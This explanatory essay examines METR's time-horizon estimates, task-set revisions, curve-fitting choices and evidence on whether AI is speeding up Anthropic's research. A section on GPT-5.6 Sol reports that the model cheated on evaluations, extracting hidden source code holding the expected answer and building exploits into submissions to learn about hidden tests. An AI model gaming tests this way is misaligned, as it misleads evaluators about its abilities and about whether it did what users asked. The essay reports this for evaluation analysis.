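METR also has to decide how much each family of similar tasks counts. A family of 16 tasks could count 16 times as much as a single task, or only as much as one. METR weights each family by the square root of its size, so this family counts four times as much. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), dropping this weighting changes horizons by less than 10%, while the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction.

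### What changed between METR's two sets of tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much a revised set of tasks can change a trend. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first study and removed 15 others, so the set grew from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised the descriptions or human times of 53 tasks. Some of the old tasks were confusing, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

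| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. At 165 days per doubling, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would reach a working month in late October 2027, four months later than at 131 days.

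METR also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops. METR ran three models with every combination of tasks and software. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | Revised tasks, Vivaria | Revised tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
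| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The revised tasks widened the gap between GPT-4o and o3 from about 10-fold to 19-fold in Vivaria, and from 13-fold to 24-fold in Inspect. In both cases, the revision almost doubled the gap. The individual estimates are noisy, but METR also concludes that the tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the changes, and the software only a small part.

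METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time of 131 days falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of the tasks in the revised set come from the original one.

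The way METR creates tasks could also make the trend steeper. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, explains in a note for METR (2026) that the organisation mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. If METR guesses those tasks well, the next models will do well on them. METR considers the revised set better overall, which is reasonable given the faults that the revision removed. But testing more models on the revised tasks won't show whether 131 days or 165 days is closer to the rate on software work in general.

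### Few long tasks, and fewer with measured times

The revised set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even this expanded set as nearly saturated.

METR has timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but six of them had measured times. It also had few tasks in the range that leading models were passing through in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 between one and four hours.

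With so few long tasks, a single one can change the result. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours before a correction in March, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved it to 8 or 20. More long tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

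The task lengths are uncertain. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the designer of one task complains that METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Even random errors in estimates of task length can bias the longest horizons. A task is more likely to end up among the longest if METR has overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

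Errors that affect only long tasks are worse for a forecast than errors that affect every task equally. METR's estimated time horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon arrives in July 2027. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the date would be four and a half months later. If it had overstated only Opus 4.6's horizon by that factor, each past doubling would have taken 159 days, and the date would be almost eight months later, in March 2028. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about METR's estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

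### How the fitted curve moves the horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its software had used regularization that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length for strong models, whose 50% points lie near the long end of the task set, and at a shorter length for weak models, so the mistake exaggerated growth. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. The doubling times from January, including the 131 days, predate the fix.

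The corrected curve can still give strange results. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, and the flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. Removing the short failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

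METR then compared several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon without any new failures on short ones. Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's internal data, where success on long tasks at least doubled but the calculated 80% horizon barely moved. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. A statistician who works with METR replied that Moss's approach to the 80% horizons was correct.

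Including public tasks also affects the measured horizons. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Without these tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This fall comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 25% to 86% on the scaling-law experiment described at the start, and from 0% to 100% on turning GPT-2 into a chatbot.

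Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also does well on other tasks that involve making a program or training run as efficient as possible. Forecasters of AI research should probably keep the RE-Bench tasks, because they are closer to that work than most of the set. But the result shows how strongly a few tasks of one kind can affect the horizon.

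Using only private tasks and correcting for noisy task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to between 5 and 6 hours with four of the five curves METR tried. The fifth gave no estimate because in some cases it did not cross 50%. A horizon of 5 to 6 hours is a little over one doubling below 12 hours, so a one-month horizon would arrive about five months later if the doubling time stayed the same.

### The nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

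All these curves assume a particular relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated that relationship from METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In their first statistical model, the probability *p* of completing a task of human time *t* is

logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂(*t*))

As in METR's formula, each AI has its own ability, *a*. The slope *b* is the same for all of them, and so is *f*, which converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula uses a straight line for *f*, while Nguyen and Fithian use a *spline*, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can rise quickly in one place and slowly in another. METR had already tried flexible curves without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI. A shared curve can be fitted to the results of all the AIs.

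Their second model uses item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, to infer each task's difficulty from the AIs' results. A task's difficulty is *f*(log₂(*t*)) plus two adjustments, one for its family and one for the task itself. A debugging task, or its whole family, can therefore be harder for AI than other tasks of the same length. The model also allows the results of repeated attempts to be correlated. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. Running the same AI on the same task again therefore adds less information than METR's original method assumes.

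The two statisticians tested the models by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. Both models were more accurate than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three methods gave almost the same curves.

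The estimated *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes a tenfold gain easier in that range than above it. As a hypothetical example, suppose each doubling of task length lowers the logit by 0.1 in the flat range and by 0.6 above it. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the logit by about 0.33 in the flat range and by about 2 above it.

- An AI with a 3-minute horizon already succeeds at 42% of 30-minute tasks. Raising its ability by 0.33 gives it a 30-minute horizon.
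- An AI with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at only 12% of 5-hour tasks. It needs an increase of 2.0, six times as much, to reach a 5-hour horizon.

The two gains look the same on METR's chart. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks, since something other than length may determine how hard the tasks in that range are. A different set of tasks might have a flat stretch elsewhere, or none at all.

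Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, though their correction moves some of the older AIs' horizons outside METR's intervals. When they rescaled their estimates of ability and plotted them by release date, the points almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The match was closer than with their corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its scale in minutes is misleading.

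Converting ability into hours is harder at the lengths that matter most for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian warn that *f* could be unusually flat or steep beyond the longest tasks METR has. Suppose ability keeps rising at the pace that has doubled horizons every 131 days. If each doubling beyond 30 hours takes only half as much added ability as before, the date when horizons reach one month moves from June 2027 to January 2027. If each takes twice as much, it moves to May 2028. Cotra's argument that long projects are easier to divide favours the earlier date. But most month-long projects involve working with other people, which none of METR's tasks require.

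### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025 and found large differences between fields. In software, science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, leading models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. When the models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web page, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

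The gaps can be even wider outside these benchmarks. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

A skill that starts far behind is less of a problem for a forecast than one that improves slowly. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would take about two years at 131 days each. But if some part of research improved only as fast as self-driving, the 3.8 doublings from 12 hours to a working month would take more than six years. METR expects the last skills that AI masters to determine when it can automate its own research. The nine benchmarks include few skills where AI is still weak.

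In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a person barely predicts whether AI will succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. More expensive freelance programming jobs presumably take longer, but on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of such jobs, price didn't predict whether o1 could do a job, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

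The weak relationship between length and success extends to office work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge how 41 models did on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Each doubling of length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.08, compared with about 0.4 for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. The slope varied between types of job and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of them.

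When the curve is this flat, the same answers give very different horizons under different standards for success. The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report imply that the 50% horizon for all the models together is roughly 100 hours if an answer only has to be minimally sufficient, 2.6 hours if it has to be as good as an average worker's, and less than a second if it has to be better.

A flat curve also makes horizons appear to grow quickly, because a small increase in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of tasks that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. Yet success on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025, and failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The failure rate is more useful than the doubling time to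 someone planning to hand over office work.

### One model with three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on what counts as success. When METR (2026) evaluated it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

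| How METR scores the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

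A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours probably underestimates ability. The figure is more useful for predicting how often the agent will do what its user asked. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons from the same model and tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. Using the trend this way is sensible in a risk assessment, but the conclusion about Sol then can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

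The last point in the older series is Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 17.4 hours. Barry, who wrote METR's March analysis, notes that METR tested an early version that seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April. A forecaster who starts from 17.4 hours may therefore be starting too low, which is a separate problem from the shortage of long tasks.

### METR's replies to its critics

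METR accepts many of the criticisms of individual horizons. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous record. METR's averages of human times would also be about 25% higher if it used the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean.

Critics such as Witkin also object to the contractors METR timed. METR replies that they are skilled professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience. This reply addresses their competence but not whether METR timed enough of them.

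Kwa stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. His main defence is that errors in task lengths can't change the slope much, because the tasks cover roughly a 10,000-fold range. That range is 13.3 doublings, so even if METR had overstated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of four relative to the shortest, the true doubling time would be less than a fifth longer.

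The defence is weaker for the faster recent rates. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are only 7.7 doublings apart, so the same fourfold error would make the doubling time since 2023 about a third longer. The lengths of most tasks at the top of that range are also estimates. The choice of tasks is therefore a considerable problem for forecasts that rely on the 131-day or 89-day rate, but a minor one for those that extend the trend since 2019.

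Kwa is less confident that METR can make its tasks representative of real work. Companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so METR would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments to avoid overstating what models can do. He says such tasks are hard to build. The longer and more open-ended tasks that Newsroom America describes in METR's November 2026 update may help. But unless METR has rerun older models on them, as it did in January, a steeper or flatter trend line could again come from the tasks rather than the models.

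## Whether progress has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

When a trend line gets steeper and the choice of tasks doesn't explain it, a forecaster still has to decide whether the faster pace will last. The best models have gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model. At that rate, a model 15 points above the current best is a year away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rate 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025. At the faster rate, the same gain would take just over six months.

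The table adds two other possibilities. In one, scores jump by 5 points and then rise at the old rate. In the other, the rate starts at 1.9 times the old one and doubles every year.

| Pace of progress | Time to gain 15 points | Time to gain 45 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 12 months | 36 months |
| A jump of 5 points, then 15 a year | 8 months | 32 months |
| 28.5 points a year | 6 months | 19 months |
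| 28.5 points a year at first, doubling every year | 5 months | 13 months |

A single jump saves four months, however distant the milestone is. A lasting increase in the rate saves more time for distant milestones than for near ones. If the rate then keeps rising, a milestone 45 points away arrives another six months earlier, but one 15 points away arrives hardly any earlier.

How long a speed-up lasts depends on its cause. If companies found a better way to train models, the pace may fall back once they have gained most of what that method can offer. If AI is doing part of the research, better AI should speed up the research further.

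### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested four measures of progress for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a measure it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

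Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to only the earliest models and checked the curve's predictions for later ones, then added the next data point and repeated this. The best curve was the one with the smallest typical error over the following six months. This is a fairer test than measuring how closely a curve matches the data it was fitted to, because flexible curves nearly always match that data better.

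On three of the measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that steepen over time. Two lines predicted best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means a constant doubling time, so this result implies that the time horizon began doubling faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

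WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, which Epoch AI suggests may be because recent training hasn't focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures, and AI progress on research that a person has to judge may not have sped up as much.

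Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The two-line version also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known to treat reasoning models separately. The test is still good evidence that the pace changed, but the change could have happened without AI doing any research, since companies started using more reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets within the same few months.

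Progress in released models has been steadier since then. The best ECI score rose by 14 points a year between September 2024 and the start of September 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a gain of about 16 points a year. Mowshowitz acknowledges that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

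### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's investigators were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, together doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records, including benchmark scores, computing use, headcount and spending on agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

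The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR could include models that Anthropic never released because it used the date when most employees got access to them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training finished between July and October. They added data points after what might otherwise have been only a one-time jump, which made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible.

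The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of analysis. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The difficulty assumption matters because AECI has no natural unit. Suppose a new model solves five problems that no earlier model could. This counts as a large advance if the analysts assume that the hardest problems differ greatly in difficulty, but a small one if they assume the problems are all about equally hard. More problems that current models can't solve would help, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny.

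Most of the METR staff on the project nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range reflects their judgement of all the evidence, including evidence that isn't public.

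Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still say where redactions affected its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

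That is a reasonable argument for withholding the techniques behind the speed-up, but a less convincing one for withholding a plain measure of its size. Brinsa describes an example from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

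The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter in practice, but readers of the public version could have thought the true figure was 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, and concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

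There are reasons to trust METR's judgement despite the missing evidence. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Mowshowitz also notes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it expected. But METR depends on companies for access, and it admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

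### Could something other than AI explain it?

Larger training runs usually produce better models, so computing power could also explain faster progress, but only if training runs had started growing more quickly. Steady growth was already part of the old trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training runs wasn't the cause.

This rules out only one of the resources that research uses. Researchers also need chips for small experiments, and a company can hire more researchers. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It also notes in its report that a clear acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input, because further improvements get harder to find.

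A slow starting period would also make the later pace look faster. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, about 11 months into METR's 19-month comparison period. If Anthropic had gained 10 points a year before that model and 20 points a year after it (the smallest increase in Epoch AI's range for reasoning models), the average over the whole period would be about 14 points a year. Progress since October 2025, at 1.9 times that average, would be 27 points a year, which is only 1.35 times the pace just before.

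These numbers are hypothetical, but METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate may be too high. If Anthropic started behind its competitors, some of its later speed could also come from adopting methods others had already found. That gain ends once a company has caught up.

METR partly checked this by adding models from other developers, which reduced the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR explains the gap by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 exaggerates Anthropic's acceleration. For forecasting when any company will have the first automated researcher, 1.4 also seems a better summary of the industry than 1.9.

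A fast-growing company can make the whole industry seem to accelerate even when no company's growth rate has changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He found that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

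For example, suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A forecaster who extended that acceleration would soon predict growth above tenfold, although neither company has grown that fast.

METR avoids this problem by looking at one company, but its finding can't be extended to other companies without evidence from inside them. OpenAI's gain of roughly 16 points a year shows little sign of a doubling, though that figure covers only released models, and OpenAI may also have stronger unreleased ones.

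The last alternative is that only some abilities have sped up. AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. The company's records can't settle this, because a broader benchmark would need tasks that are hard to grade. METR also says the error could run in the other direction, because AECI has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in the real world.

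### How much of the speed-up does AI account for?

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI. If *A* is the total acceleration and *s* is AI's share of it, then

AI's multiplier = 1 + *s* · (*A* − 1)

If *A* is 1.9 and *s* is 80%, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, the figure the AI Futures forecasters used when they brought their dates forward in November. The table shows how much this multiplier changes across METR's range for the total.

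| Total acceleration | If AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The multiplier compares the current pace with the pace before October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. If AI had sped up progress by 10% in that earlier period, a multiplier of 1.7 would mean Anthropic now progresses almost 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI.

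Bot Mutiny calls the 80% a guess that METR describes as substantially uncertain, and no experiment produced it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR based its figure partly on ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training and partly on what people told it about their work. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

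AI could plausibly speed up research this way, because cheaper experiments are useful even if AI never has a good idea of its own. This also fits METR's finding that people still do the research with AI's help. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

Properly measuring how much of any speedup is due to AI would require some teams to work without it. Anthropic has little reason to arrange that, and if teams shared code and results, those without AI would still benefit from it. The other evidence therefore comes from individual workers, and forecasters have to use it to infer the effect on the whole company.

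### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR considered the result very loose evidence.

Even if the staff were right, the company's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast. Suppose building a better model used to take 100 days, with 45 days of staff work and 55 days of waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their work takes just under 4 days, and the total falls to 59. The company progresses 1.7 times as fast, the same as AI's multiplier above.

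In this example, making the staff infinitely productive would raise the figure only to 1.8, because the waiting would remain. Researchers can partly overcome that limit by running more experiments at once or choosing better ones. But a forecaster who extends a rising survey average could predict an enormous acceleration that the slower parts of the work would prevent.

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown result is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant because Anthropic's surveys rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

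METR's later study of developers found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, but it probably missed some of the people who benefit most from AI. Participants in this kind of trial must do some tasks without AI, so those who benefit most from it have the most to lose by joining. As AI becomes more useful, they lose more by taking part, and the results can become less representative. Paying participants more could reduce this problem but would make large trials expensive.

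Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, but they have other problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected, among other things, to the number of people surveyed, how the company framed the survey and how coarse the questions were. METR also criticised Anthropic in the review for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration, and six months later it thought one was under way.

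### Can merged code reveal a researcher's uplift?

Code output can be counted rather than estimated from memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines regardless of quality.

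Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large effect. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double researchers' total output in all the economic models he tried. He stresses that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

A simple version of such a model shows how the argument works. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else, such as ideas and analysis, so that

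output = code^α · other work^(1 − α)

The exponent *α* measures how much code contributes to output. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^α. That factor is 2 if *α* is one third, about 1.5 if it is 0.2, and about 2.8 if it is 0.5.

The assumption about quality matters at least as much. If agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same program, the real increase in code is fourfold, and with *α* at one third the uplift falls from 2 to 1.6. People may also merge code for small conveniences that they would never have spent a day writing. Such code has some value, but less per line than the code they used to write.

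Kwa's calculation therefore shows that the code data are compatible with a twofold uplift, but not that the uplift was that large. An uplift in researchers' output also isn't the same as an acceleration in model progress, for the reason given in the 100-day example. Still, it would be surprising if an eightfold increase in code at an AI company had no effect on its research, and even a cautious version of the calculation puts the uplift well above 1.

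### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks automation through its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so the result could change if a newer model judges it differently. The index also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks, since many small tasks might outweigh a single important decision.

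In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extends these data and projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August passes 50% in February 2027 and reaches 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early February 2027.

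Both curves depend on the remaining tasks being like the ones Claude already leads. If companies automate the easiest work first, the last tenth of the work could take longer to automate than the first half. The index can also rise without research speeding up if Claude takes over work that people already did quickly. It is more useful for tracking who does the research than for estimating how fast it goes.

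### Measuring models before anyone adds a scaffold

All these measures mix a new model with something else, such as its scaffold, its users or the work they give it. Pretraining perplexity comes closer to isolating the model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and *perplexity* measures how well it does so on text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, where a token is a word or part of one. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The test involves no tools, repeated attempts or scaffold, so comparing perplexity across successive models would remove almost all the effects of the setup around them.

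Comparing models by perplexity requires testing them all on the same text, which must not have been in their training data. Analysts also need to correct for how each model divides text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so its perplexity per token can be higher even if it predicts the whole passage equally well.

Even a perfect series of perplexity measurements would leave out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what recent models can do. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when companies began using more reinforcement learning. Perplexity could therefore fall at a steady rate while the finished models improved much faster. Perplexity also has no fixed relationship to the length of project an agent can complete, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when AI will be able to do research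 on its own.

Perplexity would still help identify the cause of a speed-up. If it started to fall faster while pretraining compute grew at the old rate, the likely cause would be better data or methods, and could not be the scaffold. If benchmark scores rose faster with no change in perplexity, that would suggest reinforcement learning, inference budgets or scaffolds. METR saw historical data on how strong Anthropic's models were after pretraining and after reinforcement learning, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted the key intermediate measures, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

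### Does faster progress lead to still faster progress?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may not keep rising. Better models help researchers get more done, but the easiest improvements also run out. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

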